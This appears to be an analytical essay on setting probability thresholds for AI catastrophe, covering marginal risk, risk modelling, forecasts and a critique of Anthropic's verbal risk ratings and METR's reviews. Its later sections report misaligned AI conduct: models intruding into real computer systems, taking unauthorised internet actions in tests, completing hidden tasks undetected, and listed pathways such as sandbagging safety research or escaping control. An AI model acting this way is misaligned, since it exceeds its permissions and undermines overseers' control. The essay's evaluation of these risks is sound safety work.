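Many developers prefer to limit *marginal risk*, the change in risk a model causes relative to some baseline, rather than *absolute risk*, the total. This is often sensible because criminals would carry out cyberattacks even without AI, and a developer can hardly be held responsible for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing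 tools".

However, a marginal limit can be very lenient when the baseline risk is high. In 2024, Anthropic tentatively set its highest danger level at the point where AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was already above 1 per cent a year. AI could therefore have added roughly another percentage point a year before reaching that level, which is 100 times the most lenient limit in their range. A rise in risk from other sources would also have increased the amount of risk allowed from AI.

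The baseline may also include other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model may then seem to add little risk. If every release raises the risk by 10 per cent over the models already available, 25 releases raise it more than tenfold.

The sharpest dispute is about competitors. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic argues that one company's restraint might not make the world safer. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

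One objection to judging risk relative to competitors is that every company can use the same argument. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies already referred to competitors' models in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. They also doubt that a company can judge a rival's safeguards reliably, since it sees only part of them. Some risks also grow with the number of users, so a second careless developer adds to the harm even if the first is just as careless.

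The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, because there are only three to ten frontier developers. A commenter disputed this with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 99.2 per cent, and removing one developer lowers it to 96 per cent, so that developer's marginal contribution is only about a thirtieth of the total. If each had a 1 per cent chance instead, removing one would cut the total by about a third. The arithmetic is right, but it makes marginal risk look worse as a standard, because a developer's contribution can seem smallest when the total danger is greatest.

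Anthropic has set conditions on its use of the marginal risk argument. If it relies on the argument while the industry's absolute risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards, how that affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it promises to match or exceed those safeguards. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

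Anthropic may well be right about the effect of pausing alone, but a marginal limit cannot restrain an industry in which every company reasons this way. Five developers could each correctly conclude that stopping alone would achieve little, and all five would continue even if they all preferred a joint halt. Solving this problem requires a limit that applies to all of them, which no single company can set.

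### Who may choose the number

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limit, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. In the invented example, suppose the company receives the whole benefit of 1 unit but would go bankrupt after losing 20. Its break-even probability is 1 in 20, fifty times society's 1 in 1,000.

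The choice also involves value judgments that technical experts have no special authority to make, such as how much weight to give future generations. Jones's model suggests that people would disagree for good reasons, because poor people have more to gain from growth and might accept risks that rich people would refuse. Companies already make these judgments for everyone when they release an AI model, usually without saying so.

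For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024. Only about 127 of them answered the question about who should set thresholds of all kinds, including capability and compute thresholds. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
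|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

The experts were also very worried that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54). They wanted input from the people most affected (1.04) and, less strongly, from the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. This lack of knowledge is a better reason to exclude the public from estimating a risk than from deciding how much risk to accept.

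The results are only suggestive, since the organisers chose whom to invite and did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. The results also give a panel little guidance on how to pick a number. The experts mildly supported relying on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), all to almost the same degree, and were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02). They also tended to agree that limits from other industries might not suit AI (0.82).

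## How modellers and forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe

A risk threshold is only useful if there is a risk estimate to compare with it. Modellers combine estimates of separate factors, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Forecasters usually judge the probability of the whole event at once. Both rely on judgement where data is missing, and there is very little data on AI catastrophes.

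### Building a risk model

Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it down into events that are common enough to count, such as a pump failing or a valve sticking. This method, probabilistic risk assessment, assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that this assumption fits AI poorly, because people use AI models in open-ended settings and cannot easily see how the models reach their decisions. The European Code of Practice expects developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is.

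Some modellers estimate the risk from a few well-defined scenarios instead of the total risk. SaferAI, a nonprofit, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) works through one in detail. A gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its web software, copies and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. The expected annual damage is the number of gangs, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success.

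The modellers first estimated these four factors for attacks made without AI. Published statistics rarely gave the exact figure they needed, so they filled the gaps with assumptions. To count the gangs, they started from about 700 ransomware groups. They assumed that 200 of these have around ten members, 80 of those attack companies of the right size, 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and about 10 of those get in through a software flaw. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 40. They calculated that a gang could attempt about 150 attacks a year, but past attacks suggested 350, and they settled on 200.

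To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success at the step before. For example, they gave a gang with control of one computer a 65 per cent chance of spreading through the network, then a 90 per cent chance of collecting the data it wanted. They estimated that 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The expected damage is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

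The modellers could roughly check this figure against recorded ransom payments. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these gangs, victims would pay about $600 million in ransoms a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024, which is reasonably close. Nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe this way, because there are no past losses to add up.

### Asking experts what AI changes

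Modellers next estimate how AI changes each factor. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), calls it desirable to link an AI model's abilities directly to risk. Without such a link, the modellers rely on expert judgement, as the nuclear industry does.

The modellers measured AI ability with two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The modellers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor if criminals had an AI that could solve every task up to a given one. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For each question, an expert gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. The experts then discussed their reasoning and answered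 again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from each other before they give a final answer. It is slow, as this one scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used five simulated experts, each the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional persona. Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario, so Murray and colleagues could compare them. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The choice of experts thus affected the results more than a large change in the AI's capabilities did, since replacing the AI of autumn 2025 with one that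 could solve every benchmark task only about doubled the simulated experts' most likely figure for the damage.

Human experts also made odd mistakes. One estimated that a factor's value with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently because they ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies them together. It repeats this many times to produce a range for the total. The table gives the results for AI as it was in autumn 2025, based on the simulated experts. Each range covers the middle 90 per cent of the results.

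| Factor | Best estimate without AI | Range with AI | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 4 to 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 71 to 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% | 34 |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.3 million to $1.8 million (recovery only) | 7 |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | 199 |

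AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards, and they did not model how defenders might respond. Their method also produces an expected loss rather than the probability of a disaster. They acknowledge that it may handle rare, extreme losses badly, and a risk threshold for catastrophes would depend on those losses.

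### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose a model multiplies five factors, and the top of each factor's range is ten times the bottom. The range of the product depends on whether the factors vary together. If they are independent, some will probably turn out high and others low, so the errors partly cancel. If they are also log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the combined range spans √5, or about 2.24, powers of ten, so its top is about 170 times its bottom. If the factors all rise and fall together, nothing cancels, and the top is 10⁵, or 100,000, times the bottom.

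Combining the four ranges in the table by the same method, assuming the factors are independent, gives a 200-fold range for the ransomware model, almost exactly what its simulation produced. If the four factors moved together, the range would be about 29,000-fold. The true range may well lie in between, because all four factors depend partly on how much an AI with a given benchmark score would help in a real attack. If it helps a lot, more gangs will form, each will attack more often, and more of their attacks will succeed. The published range is therefore probably too narrow, even if the range for each factor is sound.

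A wide range also makes it harder to choose a single number to report. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but argued that averages are misleading when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. A few very high values can dominate the average. For example, a log-normal distribution with the ransomware model's range has a median of about $124 million a year but an average of about $450 million. Bates preferred to say that the risk was more likely than not below 3 per cent. However, anyone weighing benefits against expected losses needs the average, because it includes the unlikely cases of enormous damage.

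### Pricing disasters that have not happened

A risk model can only include scenarios that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for finding and assessing new scenarios. First, a team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Finally, decision-makers combine these estimates into summary figures. The writers and underwriters repeat the process regularly, and each group's work helps the other improve.

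The procedure draws on a standard insurance model. In the simplest version, disasters strike at random at a constant average rate, and each loss comes from the same probability distribution. The expected loss per year is then the rate times the average loss. For example, a disaster that happens once in 200 years on average and costs $100 billion each time has an expected cost of $500 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues point out that nobody can specify the distribution of losses without some idea of what could go wrong, so the stories have to come first.

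They also recommend that the writers and underwriters work independently. This seems wise, because a detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely. A story that depends on five details, each with an even chance given the ones before it, has a probability of 1 in 32.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) called on the US government to run an exercise of this kind for the most severe AI risks. It would be modelled on the terrorism insurance programme that produced the Atlanta car bomb scenario. In that programme, the government specifies the attack, down to the wind direction, and insurers estimate what they would pay for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

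The insurers estimate their losses if the bomb goes off, but not the chance that it will. The same method applied to AI would help to estimate the loss *L* in the break-even formula, but not the probability. *Dark Speculation* would have underwriters estimate the probability too. They are used to pricing unusual risks, but they would have no past claims to work from. Their probabilities would be expert judgements like those in SaferAI's models, though an insurer that had to cover the losses would have a financial reason to get them right.

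### Public forecasts

Other researchers ask people directly for the probability of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record on mostly short-term questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent (about 800 million) of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

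The Forecasting Research Institute also collects forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading models. On 10 September 2026, the models forecast the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population and has AI as its immediate cause.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
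|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 also varied, from 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The institute takes these forecasts seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models, so the models are questionable as an independent check on those companies.

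The answers also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. When the institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance by 2050, about thirty times the figure for the larger catastrophe. California's law also sets its severity threshold close to 50 deaths, so a probability limit for the events it covers would have to be far looser than one for events that kill hundreds of millions.

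Differences in wording may also explain some of the apparent disagreement between surveys. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts put the chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions within five years at about one in five. The survey ran in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Its estimate is about 70 times the panel's 0.3 per cent by 2030, but it covers much smaller disasters.

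Some people who lead AI companies give much higher figures than the panel. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent, and that Elon Musk gave a figure of around 20 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25 per cent as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a much stronger claim. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent in August 2026, said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". These figures show how worried the speakers are, but they are too loosely defined to compare with a threshold.

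Even the panel's precise question covers the whole world, whereas a developer would have to estimate the risk from a single model. Suppose companies release 100 frontier models by 2030 and each contributes equally to the risk. The panel's forecast of 0.3 per cent then comes to about 1 in 33,000 per release, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. Its forecast of 1 per cent under rapid progress comes to 1 in 10,000, which is at the limit. But some models would be far more dangerous than others, and the forecasts do not show how to divide the risk among them.

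### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They considered three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic, which closely resemble Knight's three kinds of probability.

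Forecasters can't estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents, because no past event is similar enough. They also have no well-tested theory that predicts how people and AI systems will behave, like the physics that helps astronomers estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. They therefore rely on their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for burdensome restrictions on people who have no reason to share that judgement.

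A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster can judge the chance of a catastrophe, because the usual ways of scoring forecasts are poor at detecting errors about rare events. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to events that really have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The forecasts are a hundred times too high, but on average this worsens the score by only about 0.0001 per question. Saying 60 per cent when the true chance is 70 per cent worsens it by 0.01, a hundred times as much.

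*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy. Unlike a phrase such as "unlikely", numerical forecasts can be scored, so others can track who predicts AI progress well. They can also complement scenario planning and predictions in words. But a good record of predicting AI progress is limited evidence of skill at predicting extinction, so the reply does not fully answer the objection about extinction.

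If nobody can justify a probability of 10 per cent, treating the risk as negligible is unjustified too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some action is worthwhile, and favour policies that would help whether the risk is large or small. Their argument is stronger against using a single forecast as though it were a measurement than against publishing one so that others can examine the reasoning behind it.

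### What a record on ordinary questions shows

Forecasters do have a record on ordinary questions about AI. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published by the writer Benjamin Todd on 24 October 2026, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI models had reached 94 per cent by September.

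The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). This does not prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 60 per cent chance often happen, and some happen early. But if the experts had spread that chance evenly over the years, they would have given only about 4 per cent to each year.

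These misses are a reason to give more weight to the rapid-progress scenario. The panel's median forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.3 per cent overall and 1 per cent if progress is rapid, so even complete confidence in rapid progress would raise the forecast only about threefold, leaving it far below Amodei's figure. The company leaders' better record supports their views on how fast AI will improve, which they are well placed to know. It is much weaker evidence that powerful AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, because nothing in the record tests that.

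The forecasting record also provides less evidence than one would expect from the number of questions. If AI progresses faster than expected, forecasts of revenue, benchmark scores and mathematical discoveries will all be too low. Eighteen months of such forecasts may therefore amount to only a few independent tests, and all of them concern events that forecasters thought fairly likely.

Some researchers have tried to link questions about rare catastrophes to questions about more ordinary events. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. They worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. If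 they had found a question that clearly divided the two groups, its answer could have shown which group was closer to the truth long before any catastrophe.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* links a rare event to test results more directly. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Testers can check whether an AI model has reached that level, so forecasters can update the estimate before an epidemic happens. However, the fivefold increase is itself an expert judgement that the test results cannot verify.

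## How companies report their own level of risk

A developer knows far more about its own models than outside forecasters do, but it also has the most to lose from a high estimate. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports that rate the overall risk of each of several possible catastrophes in words such as "very low" and "low", without giving probabilities.

### From "very low" to "low"

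*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and similar models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). Anthropic has since rated this risk, which it now calls misalignment, three more times.

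| Date | Main models covered | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |

The scale is coarse, so the risk can rise without changing the rating. In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but "very low" covered both the old level and the new one. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on one test of completing hidden tasks undetected. Anthropic kept the rating at "low", partly because it had strengthened its monitoring.

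Ratings for other dangers rose too. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low". By August the rating was "low", and Anthropic was less confident in it because its most concrete tests had become too easy for its models and it saw early signs that AI was speeding up research.

Anthropic also had to correct one of its February ratings. It had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and had listed among its protections filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Those filters had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), and readers of the February report could not have discovered this. In August, Anthropic raised the February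 rating to "low" because of the lapse.

### Danger or uncertainty

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating after a series of accidents in cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed the three intrusions by Claude models into real computer systems. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

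Anthropic wrote in September that its higher risk rating reflected "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures", and that its arguments had "likely still supported" a lower one. It had not concluded that its models were more dangerous than it had thought.

But the accidents were also evidence of danger. In a later assessment, Anthropic altered the record of the British test to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned, though it noted that they were always trying to solve the exercises they were given.

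The accidents also weakened Anthropic's evidence of safety. Much of that evidence is that the company has not seen certain kinds of bad behaviour, so its strength depends on how well the company can detect them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic found its three intrusions only when it rechecked old tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

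A one-word rating cannot distinguish between these two reasons for concern. Suppose "very low" means a best estimate of 1 in 10,000, with a plausible range that reaches 1 in 1,000. Anthropic might move to "low" because its best estimate had risen to 1 in 1,000, or because the range now reached 1 in 100 while the best estimate stayed the same. Anthropic would need a safer model or stronger safeguards to address a higher best estimate, but better evidence about the same model could narrow a wider range and bring the rating down again. Anthropic had reported the two separately in February, when it rated the danger from new types of chemical and biological weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

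### How the August report divides the risk

In August, Anthropic defined misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm expected, after safeguards, from misaligned computations in its models. A computation is misaligned if it could affect the model's behavior and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's principles for its models. This definition excludes honest mistakes, as Mowshowitz notes, whereas the February one included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. The August rating is higher than February's even though it covers a narrower danger.

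Anthropic divides the total into harm through eight listed pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. The listed pathways include holding back effort on safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models, escaping Anthropic's control, and undermining government decisions.

For the eight pathways, Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from two unknown kinds: pervasive misalignment, which would show up in a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would show up only in particular ones. The expected harm from each kind is the probability that it occurs, times the harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

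| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about its probability or harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

The formula is true by definition, so it helps only if someone can estimate the factors. Anthropic does not strictly define "low". If it means 1 to 10 per cent, and the one factor that is an amount of harm is expressed as a fraction of a full catastrophe, three low factors multiply to between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 falls inside that range, so nobody could tell from three ratings of "low" whether a model met the limit.

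Known misalignment makes the problem worse because its probability is close to 1. Only two low factors remain, and they multiply to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. In the invented example, where a release brings 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe causes 1,000 units of loss, the expected loss would be between 0.1 and 10 units, so the same words could describe a worthwhile release or a reckless one.

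Verbal risk ratings are also hard to combine. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment "low", and Mowshowitz observes that the overall risk must then be at least "low", since a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low". "Low" may mean a smaller probability for one part of the risk than for the whole, but readers cannot tell without numbers.

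### Pathways that nobody has listed

Unawareness is a problem for any pathways missing from Anthropic's list of eight. Anthropic cannot estimate the probability of a pathway it has not thought of, so it argues that it searched hard enough. For each pathway on the list, it gives reasons to think that a catastrophe is unlikely or that safeguards would prevent one.

A long search is some evidence that a list is nearly complete, especially if later searches keep turning up the same items. The reasons for thinking the eight pathways are safe are much weaker evidence about any pathways missing from the list, because Anthropic had those eight in mind when it assessed its defences. Mowshowitz argues that the eight would be a fair sample of unexpected dangers only if nobody had planned for them specifically.

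The list shrank from nine pathways in the 2025 pilot to eight in the two risk reports of 2026, though Anthropic may only have merged or reworded some. Mowshowitz also argues that the accidents at OpenAI fit the list badly. Most of the harm was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process, whereas the pathways mostly describe deliberate sabotage. Anthropic overlooked the missing biological filters for eleven months even though that danger was on its list.

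Two teams could test the claim by drawing up lists independently. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times. If each team found ten pathways and nine were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 ÷ 9, or about 11. If only two were the same, it would be 10 × 10 ÷ 2, or 50, and the teams would have missed most of them. Teams with similar training would probably miss some of the same pathways, so the true number could be higher than the estimate. The method also wouldn't show how dangerous the missing pathways were.

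### The survey of 16 staff

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) later reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also examined the February report's section on automated research. The danger is that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or that people lose control of the technology. Anthropic rated this risk "very low", mainly because it believed Opus 4.6 could not replace its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

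The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which all 16 employees could have chosen even if they each put the chance at 40 per cent. METR considered this a significant flaw and recommended adding an option below 1 per cent or letting people enter any percentage.

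Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them individually before reporting the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them. It still warned that following up on only the more worrying answers could bias the result.

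METR considered the small sample a minor issue. It was more concerned about whether employees could judge the matter at all, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. A larger survey would not solve that problem or make the answers less coarse.

METR also questioned whether the survey supported the rating. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, it could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, and METR wanted an explicit argument for this.

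METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But the evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, and a threshold has to work before release.

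### Conflicts of interest and outside review

In February, Anthropic reasoned that its risks were low and that its work therefore passed a "societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it counted came from keeping the company in a position to do useful things. Anthropic itself estimated the risk, valued the benefit and judged whether its business should continue. Even honest staff may choose the more reassuring of two reasonable methods, and a scale of undefined words makes that easy.

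In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating although it thought its arguments supported a lower one, and it disclosed embarrassing failures. This is evidence against explaining its conduct by self-interest alone. Mowshowitz praised the company's openness but was inclined to call the risk "medium". Neither that word nor Anthropic's own term is defined, so nothing in the report can settle who is right.

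It is also unclear what the higher rating changed. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios. It released Mythos 5.1 less than three weeks later.

Outside reviewers can correct some of these problems. METR found a miscounted answer, a badly designed question and a gap in the reasoning, all of which Anthropic's staff had missed or let through. But reviewers depend on what the company shows them. METR had ten working days of access to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. A review of documents would also be unlikely to reveal a filter that had silently failed. Assessors would need to inspect the company's systems to find one.

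Reviewers also need to be free to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the research section, but it did not do so or remove anything. METR hopes to limit such powers to redactions in future. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Greg Casar asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three intrusions it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

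### Ratings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rates its models' capabilities separately by field. In December 2025, it warned that its upcoming models were likely to reach "high" in cybersecurity (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). It later could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the next level up, according to SecurityBuzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability* (2026). Google DeepMind's framework also uses capability levels for separate dangers.

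OpenAI's "high" describes an ability and Anthropic's "low" describes the danger that remains after safeguards, so the two ratings do not contradict each other. Anthropic assesses both for Mythos 5.1. It treats the model as able to give significant help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, but calls the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". Outsiders can test the ability, whereas the remaining risk also depends on who would misuse the model and how well the safeguards work.

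A common assessment would make companies easier to compare. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment of the misalignment risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

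## How small a probability the evidence can support

A company that replaced a word such as "low" with a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 would need evidence that its model stayed below the limit. Testing can provide that evidence only if tens of thousands of realistic tests produce no failures. The company could also argue from theory that a catastrophe is much less likely than any test could show, but the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be larger than the risk it estimates.

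### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long run without failures is unlikely if *p* is large, so a tester who sees one can rule out large values of *p*. At the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence, the tester rules out any value that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time.

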